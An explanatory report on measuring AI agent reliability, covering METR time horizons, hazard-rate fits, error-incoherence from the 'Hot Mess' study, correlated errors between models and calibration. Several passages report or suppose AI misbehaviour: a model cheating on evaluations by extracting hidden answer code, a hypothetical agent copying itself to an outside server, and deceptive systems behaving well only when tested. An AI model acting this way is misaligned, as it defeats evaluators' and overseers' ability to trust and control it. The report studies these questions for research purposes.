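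Giving the model a fresh context for each problem should help no matter which of these explanations is right, so the success of methods that split work into separate steps wouldn't confirm attention dilution either.

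## Task length and the required success rate

A model that does short tasks well may still fail long ones, so a single accuracy figure describes it poorly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, chooses a success rate and finds the task length at which a model achieves it, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

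### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure task length, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.

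The model then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the success rates. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The formula gives a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of *t*. The 50% horizon is *h*, because the formula equals one half when *t* = *h*. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, $(t/h)^\beta$ must equal ¼, so the 80% horizon is $h\times 4^{-1/\beta}$. That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1, and less if *β* is smaller.

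The human times are a weak point. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most testers fail and a few finish in an hour counts as a one-hour task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the testers were a small and biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and says that people who already know a project would probably be faster than its testers. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that agents succeeded only 46% of the time in October on the company's research tasks of two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's data overstate what models can do in practice.

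### Horizons at 50% and 80%

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time, rather than 50%, has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

The table adds five models from a refit of METR's newer task suite. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives *h* and 1/*β* for each model, which determine its 80% horizon.

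| Model | Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR, old suite | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR, old suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| o3 | Zhao, new suite | 3 h 8 min | 41 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | Zhao, new suite | 4 h 1 min | 42 min | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Zhao, new suite | 4 h 54 min | 52 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Zhao, new suite | 11 h 4 min | 1 h 8 min | 0.10 |
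| GPT-5.2 | Zhao, new suite | 17 h 9 min | 2 h 9 min | 0.13 |

These numbers depend heavily on the details of the fit. Zhao weights the tasks differently from METR and leaves out any that a model attempted only once. That gives GPT-5.2 a 50% horizon of 17 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about six. Refitting the old suite gives Opus 4.5 horizons of 2 hours 12 minutes at 50% and 33 minutes at 80%, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25 instead of 0.09. The change of suite matters less for the 50% horizon. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, the results mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

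Those margins are wide for the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

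Cheating also complicates horizon estimates. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends heavily on how one detects and counts its attempts to cheat. Sol made such attempts more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Evaluators could count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and each choice gives a different curve.

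METR published results from a larger set of tasks on November 20. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

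*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Such figures normally refer to a 50% success rate, and the table shows how much shorter the task length can be at 80%.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the two horizons. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. In the terms of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, its hazard rate is constant. If the rate is *λ*, the chance of reaching the end of a task of length *t* is

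$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

This is the $p^n$ model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success: an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for a required success rate *p* is $T_p=-\ln p/\lambda$. Dividing by the 50% horizon removes *λ*:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

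The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 of the 50% horizon for every model, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it.

Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 with 0.32 and judged the difference to be within the noise, which was reasonable with only one model. But every ratio in the table is below 0.32, some by a factor of three. The rows aren't independent, because the models attempted many of the same tasks, but noise alone should have put some ratios above 0.32.

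Human success rates also fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the correct prediction is 0.4% and the gap is much larger than he thought.

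### Ord's revision

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *s* sets the overall scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises as the task goes on if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. When it falls, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

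The result led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), which puts *k* at about 0.6 for most agents. With that value, the 80% horizon is $0.32^{1/0.6}$, or 0.15, of the 50% horizon, close to the table's ratio for recent models. The 99% horizon falls from 1/69 to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon.

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower *k* does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Hamilton also found that larger models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower *k*. If this is right, developers have made agents fail less often at every stage but have not made them recover from mistakes as well as people do.

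The Weibull curve doesn't fit better than METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Opus 4.5's published horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% imply a *k* of 0.48, but Ord reports that the fit to all its results gave a value similar to other agents'.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a declining hazard

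A more basic problem is that the curve combines different tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of failure in every ten-minute stretch, and the other half are practically impossible, with an 80% chance. The hazard is constant in every task. The average over all tasks behaves differently:

| Length of task | Easy tasks solved | Near-impossible tasks solved | All tasks solved | Apparent chance of failure in the last ten minutes |
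|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 98% | 20% | 59% | 41% |
| 20 min | 96% | 4% | 50% | 15% |
| 30 min | 94% | 0.8% | 47% | 5% |
| 40 min | 92% | 0.2% | 46% | 3% |

The agent's failures on near-impossible tasks come early, so the attempts still going after half an hour are almost all on easy tasks. This makes the agent seem to become more dependable as it goes along. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

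Among tasks in METR's data that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and about a third never, with mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that a model's runs on a task all end the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were unrelated.

Zhao proves that measuring the curve more precisely can't solve the problem, because any logistic horizon curve with *β* of 1 or less can come either from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks whose hazards rise. Weibull curves with *k* below 1 have the same ambiguity, so Hamilton's values don't establish that the hazard declines within any task.

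The mix also gives "80% horizon" two possible meanings. It can be the task length at which a model succeeds in 80% of attempts, averaged over all tasks, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that the choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps because the difficulty stays the same. In the example, an easy ten-minute task succeeds 98% of the time, so two separate runs both succeed 96% of the time, the same rate as a single run of an easy 20-minute task. The two rates also match for the near-impossible tasks, at 4%, and therefore for the average, at 50%. With constant hazards, succeeding at a task twice is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long, whatever the mix of easy and near-impossible tasks.

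If instead all the tasks were equally hard and the hazard declined over time, every ten-minute task would succeed 59% of the time. Two runs would both succeed only 35% of the time, but a single 20-minute run would succeed 50% of the time, because the hazard would be lower in its second half. The single-run curve is the same in both cases, so only repeated runs can distinguish them.

Zhao estimates that if the hazard within each task follows a Weibull distribution with shape *k*, two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed as often as one run of a task of length $2^{1/k}t$. The multiplier $2^{1/k}$ is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it declines during the task and less than 2 if it rises.

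METR's data show no sign of a decline. Across dozens of variants of the analysis, no model's 95% interval for 1/*k* was entirely above 1. For the five leading models in the old suite, every interval was entirely below 1 when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which reduces the effect of temporary faults that runs might share. When Zhao compared all runs, this was true of all five models in eight of twelve variants. A separate analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, is consistent with this. It found that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, whereas constant hazards would shorten it by a factor of 4.

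The evidence for rising hazards is less secure. In the main analysis of the new suite, nine of ten leading models had intervals entirely below 1, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed on people. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, apart from the effect of length itself, and that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour task. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. A *k* above 1 might mean that errors build up during a task, or only that the difficulty of tasks for models rises faster than the time people need to do them.

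### A study that reports rising hazards

Experiments that vary the length of the same kind of task avoid part of this difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances, in 10,664 attempts. It reports that the hazard rises within an attempt, based on a fall in average accuracy per step from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

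That drop isn't evidence that the hazard, the chance of a fatal error given none so far, is rising. Mittal's average includes steps taken after an error, and the models rarely recovered from mistakes, so later steps would be less accurate on average even if the hazard were constant. A constant chance of error per step also best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

Another task in the study provides better evidence. The agent follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of chains with eight links. With a constant hazard, it would have completed 75% of chains with 16 links, but it completed only 13%. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 100% at four links to 20% at eight. A mix of easy and hard chains can't explain such steep drops, because mixing makes success fall more slowly with length than it would under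 a constant hazard.

The percentages are consistent with 15 attempts per length, a small sample, but the drops are too large to be chance. They show that some agents fail at a rising rate on one artificial task. However, the models were old by September 2026. Also, 21% of attempts across the study included a reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks. The rising failure rate may therefore have been caused by the format of the tool calls rather than worsening reasoning.

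Mittal's projections also illustrate the effect of mixing. They give a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, supposedly from a constant reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The published figures make sense if Mittal calculated success separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. The hazard would then appear to decline in the averaged curve, even though it was constant for each combination.

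### The 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. If faults made three of the new suite's 228 tasks impossible to pass, and those three were spread evenly across the task lengths, even a perfect agent's success rate would be below 99% at every length.

Extrapolating from the published horizons doesn't work either. Opus 4.5's two figures on the old suite lead to very different answers:

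| Assumption | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, based on the 50% horizon | 4.2 minutes |
| Constant hazard, based on the 80% horizon | 1.2 minutes |
| Logistic curve through both | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve through both | 2.5 seconds |

The longest estimate is a hundred times the shortest. The estimates depend on the data as well as the curve, since the logistic curve from Zhao's refit of the new suite gives 57 seconds for the same model. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's value, which led Ord to call such horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

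METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In its original data, they doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. That expectation may be right, but it concerns only the 99% horizon's growth rate, not its length. The ratios in Zhao's refit also tend to be lower for newer models. If that isn't noise, the stricter horizons are growing more slowly.

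A 99% horizon can't be longer than an 80% horizon, so for the models in the table it is at most roughly an hour or two, and probably far less. This limit applies to the average over METR's tasks. On a particular job, a model might succeed more than 99% of the time even if the job takes a person all day, and GPT-5 may do so on some of the tasks it always solved. Showing this would take about 300 successes in a row, and METR made only six attempts per task.

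## Random errors and systematic errors

A model that fails a question twice may make the same mistake both times or two different mistakes. Pass@1 and pass^k can't distinguish these cases because they record only whether an attempt succeeded. Statisticians distinguish them by splitting error into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes.

Take a question with four options, A to D, of which A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest, so that B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose that in ten attempts a model chooses A four times, B three times, C three times and D never. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance from the average answer to the correct one:

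$$(1-0.4)^2+0.3^2+0.3^2+0^2=0.54$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to the average answer. That squared distance is 0.54 for each A and 0.74 for each B or C, so the variance is

$$0.4\times 0.54+0.6\times 0.74=0.66$$

Together they make up the average squared error, 1.20. Error-incoherence is the share of it that comes from variance:

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}=\frac{0.66}{1.20}=0.55$$

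| Ten attempts (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A, 3 B, 3 C | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 10 B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 A, 6 B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times out of ten, its error-incoherence is zero, as the name suggests. But whenever all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its error-incoherence equals its success rate, so a model that makes the same mistake one time in ten and is otherwise right scores 0.90.

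When results are pass or fail, error-incoherence is the chance that a model would succeed on a new attempt at a task it has just failed. Of the two models compared earlier, which both average 90%, model A would score 0.9 because it fails a random tenth of its attempts at every task, and model B would score 0 because it always fails the same tasks. Unlike outcome consistency, error-incoherence ignores tasks that a model always solves.

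### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Many arguments about AI risk assume that a very capable system would pursue its goals consistently, including any wrong goal it had acquired. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption in a blog post, pointing out that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, are often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea experimentally in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

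The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks were of four kinds:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects
- the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, scored by unit tests
- questions about the model's own attitudes, for example towards someone disconnecting it
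- an artificial optimisation task for small models that the researchers trained themselves.

Each language model attempted every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten prompts with different worked examples and ran each prompt three times, so the variance includes both sensitivity to the prompt and inconsistency across attempts at the same prompt. In the main results, the models gave a probability for each option, and the researchers used a logarithmic version of the decomposition. Squared error showed the same pattern.

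On every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. On GPQA, bias (systematic error) and variance (random error) both increased with the length of reasoning, but variance increased faster.

The finding that error-incoherence rises on harder tasks isn't true by definition, though Imran calls it trivial in the comments on a critique of the paper. He argues that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason for consistent misbehaviour to increase as well, so the share of variance must rise. But bias includes any mistake that a model repeats, not only misbehaviour. Harder questions could easily have produced more repeated mistakes, for example if each had one tempting wrong option that the model always chose, and error-incoherence would then have fallen.

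Difficulty could still explain the correlation, since models reason for longer on harder questions. The researchers therefore divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests this could be because a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answer options, while a longer one can make a plausible case for any of them. In that case, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear with any model. The critique disputes only whether long reasoning makes models less consistent, not the correlation itself.

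Raising the reasoning effort setting improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning that happened to run long had a different effect. The researchers suggest that a higher setting lets a model backtrack and correct itself more effectively. An unusually long attempt at a fixed setting may instead mean that the model is struggling.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. In the worked example, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and error-incoherence from 0.55 to 0.11, but bias² would still be 0.54. Averaging is rarely possible when an agent takes actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting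 a file or sending a payment.

### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent than those of smaller models on the questions with the shortest reasoning, but more incoherent on the questions with the longest. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the harder questions. Google's Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the increase in incoherence on the hardest questions.

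RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the Anthropic paper emphasizes its results selectively. The paper's abstract states that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he counts more experiments in which error-incoherence fell or didn't change as model size increased. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. He thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise.

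Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings in which the researchers compared systems by intelligence show a robust increase. Neither tested existing language models. One was a survey from his 2023 post, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The smarter entities tended to rank as less coherent. The survey shows how people perceive them but doesn't measure their errors.

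In the other setting, the optimisation task, the researchers trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point on average, but bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

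The models ran at temperature zero, so the variance in this experiment must come from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem. If a model always drifted off course in the same way from a given starting point, the experiment would count that repeatable error as variance.

Sohl-Dickstein also states a weaker conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent. The results support this conclusion, but not the general claim that larger models' errors are more incoherent.

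### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They expect people to give more capable systems longer tasks, on which errors are more incoherent, and greater size doesn't reliably correct this. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

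They don't conclude that such systems would be safe. A system could still consistently pursue a bad goal that its training had rewarded by mistake, and they think this problem deserves relatively more attention.

The prediction concerns the mix of errors, which can become more random even as total error falls. If an old system has a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and a new one has 0.01 and 0.04, total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and asks why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answers that if such a model did pursue a wrong goal, it would at least not pursue the same one in every run.

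That answer works only if the failures differ from one another. If an agent copied itself to an outside server in the same way in 5% of its runs and otherwise behaved well, its error-incoherence would be 0.95. By this measure the agent would be a hot mess, even though its failures were identical and might serve a goal.

After RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for rushing the accompanying blog post and revised it, but stood by the paper. The original post called the results "evidence" about future failures, and the revised post calls them "a piece of evidence".

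David Johnston, another commenter, gives a better argument for the link between variance and goals than the paper does. A common worry is that training will make a system good at achieving goals in general before it settles which goals the system pursues. Such a system would pursue its goals competently, so its failures should lean in a consistent direction. Frequent inconsistent failures would then be evidence against the worry, though Johnston considers the evidence from these experiments extremely weak.

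RobertM replies that a deceptive system could behave well whenever it was being tested. Sohl-Dickstein argues that deception would appear as bias, because a deceptive system consistently reaches an outcome that nobody intended. He is right only if the test includes a situation where the system acts on its hidden goal. Otherwise, the test measures the system's ordinary mistakes.

Benchmark answers are also a poor measure of a model's goals. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it probably has a misconception about chemistry. The questions about disconnection are more relevant to goals, and on one of them Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time. But the researchers chose that example for its high variance, and a model's stated attitude to disconnection may not predict what it would do. The researchers acknowledge that their method requires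 a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

The measure doesn't identify causes either. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that loses track of an earlier instruction, one that never looks for a warning it could easily have found, and one that understands the situation and still does harm. It suggests repeating failed runs with the key information placed just before the decision, then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persisted in both tests would point to a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts that lost information accounts for most incoherent errors but reports no results.

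The paper's models also date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Ordinary scores can't replace it because they don't show whether a model fails the same prompts every time. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam are consistent both with always failing 12 prompts and with failing 24 prompts half the time. If answers are counted only as right or wrong, its error-incoherence would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

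### Mistakes that different models share

Repeating a question doesn't expose bias, but a second model can, provided that the two don't make the same mistake.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

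Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even students who had never met would probably agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Agreement was even stronger on Colombian law, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was less accurate than the best single model.

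Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If *n* judges have an average error correlation *ρ*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

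$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

uncorrelated judges. For these three, that is 1.4.

Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong in fewer than 1% of the cases in which they agreed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would be wrong in about 5% of those cases, so the second judge would add little.

Faulty reference answers could explain much of this correlation. When the reference is wrong, every judge that gets the case right is marked as making the same error. If judges made independent mistakes 4% of the time and 4% of the reference answers were wrong, the judges' errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues checked this effect by flipping up to 10% of the references at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But their judges were weaker open-weight models that were wrong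 more than a third of the time, so a few faulty references made little difference. For judges with an 8% error rate, the same number of faulty references could account for half of all apparent errors.

The other results fit this explanation fairly well. Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with one another, but they shared few with the open-weight judges. The average correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was 0.07, close to the roughly 0.09 that the imaginary test would produce. Real shared blind spots among strong models could produce the same pattern, so someone would have to recheck the disputed reference answers to settle the question.

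Pairwise correlations also can't show how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, and every pair of models has exactly one failure in common. All three might fail the first question, and a different model might fail each remaining question. Or all three might solve the first question, and a different pair might fail each remaining question. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

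Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly counted how often models failed together. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. This joint failure rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%) was more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. No method that selects one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Some of the 17 problems may have wrong answer keys, or the grading program may not have recognised the form of some correct answers.

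Joint failures rose to 12.7% when Chen removed the answer options from GPQA questions. With four options, a lucky guess by any one model prevents a joint failure, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share.

The correlation between two companies' models can vary greatly from task to task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, while correlations within another group of models averaged 0.90. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older Claude and Gemini models had a correlation of 0.74 over 568 questions. That figure is higher partly because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Even so, a low correlation on one kind of task doesn't guarantee that two models can catch each other's mistakes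 on another.

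## Whether a failure can be predicted

A failure does much less harm if the user can predict it, because they can then check the answer, give the task to a person or decline to use the model for it. For example, an assistant might draft 100 letters, ten of which contain an error. Checking a letter costs $5, and fixing an error after posting costs $100. If the office knows which ten letters are doubtful, it can check them for $50. If it doesn't, it has to check all 100 for $500 or post them unchecked and spend $1,000 fixing the errors. If a check cost more than $10, checking every letter would cost more than fixing the errors later, so the office would post them unchecked.

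The economist Joshua Gans compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some sturdy and some wobbly. *How can we tell good AI from bad?* in The Straits Times explains that a traveller who can't tell which planks will give way may sensibly row instead, even if most of the planks are sound. Harder tasks also tend to be harder to check, so unpredictable errors can become a bigger problem as people give models harder work.

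### Stated confidence

A user can ask a model how confident it is in each answer. Suppose the model attempts *N* tasks and reports a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 for task *i*, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. The tester sorts the tasks into groups with similar confidence. In each group *b*, which has $n_b$ tasks, the tester compares the average confidence $\bar c_b$ with the share solved, $\bar y_b$:

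$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if confidence separates successes from failures perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

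$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Two hypothetical agents each solve 80 of 100 tasks. Agent C reports 80% confidence on every task, while Agent D reports 95% on the tasks it solved and 90% on the tasks it failed.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Agent D | 0.22 | 1 | 0.164 |

Agent D's confidence is 5 points too low on 80 tasks and 90 points too high on 20, so its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22. This figure depends on how the confidence levels are grouped. If 90% and 95% fall in the same group, the average confidence is 94%, the success rate is 80% and the error drops to 0.14.

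Agent D is far more useful despite its poor calibration. A user who checks the 20 answers marked 90% will catch every failure, while a user who checks 20 of agent C's answers will catch four on average. The user could also learn from past results that agent D's "90%" means failure, but agent C's reports are all identical, so no amount of past data would help the user tell which answers will fail. The two agents' Brier scores are nearly the same, with C's slightly better. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so discrimination is worth examining separately.

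Their own results show why. They asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that recent models were better calibrated. But on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files, discrimination had not improved noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models. Rising accuracy alone could produce this pattern. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.35 when its accuracy is 60% and 0.05 when its accuracy is 90%, but its discrimination is 0.5 in both cases.

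Wrong answer keys distort these measures too, because an agent that solves a task and confidently reports success will look overconfident if the key is wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, predictability improved for almost every agent.

### Why models guess

A model that recognises its own uncertainty can also say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student's best guess has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and a blank earns none, so the student should always guess.

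*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than declining when wrong answers and blanks both score zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including GPQA and SWE-bench, give no credit for declining.

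If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, guessing earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. That is above zero only if

$$q>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise hold back. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Their 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.

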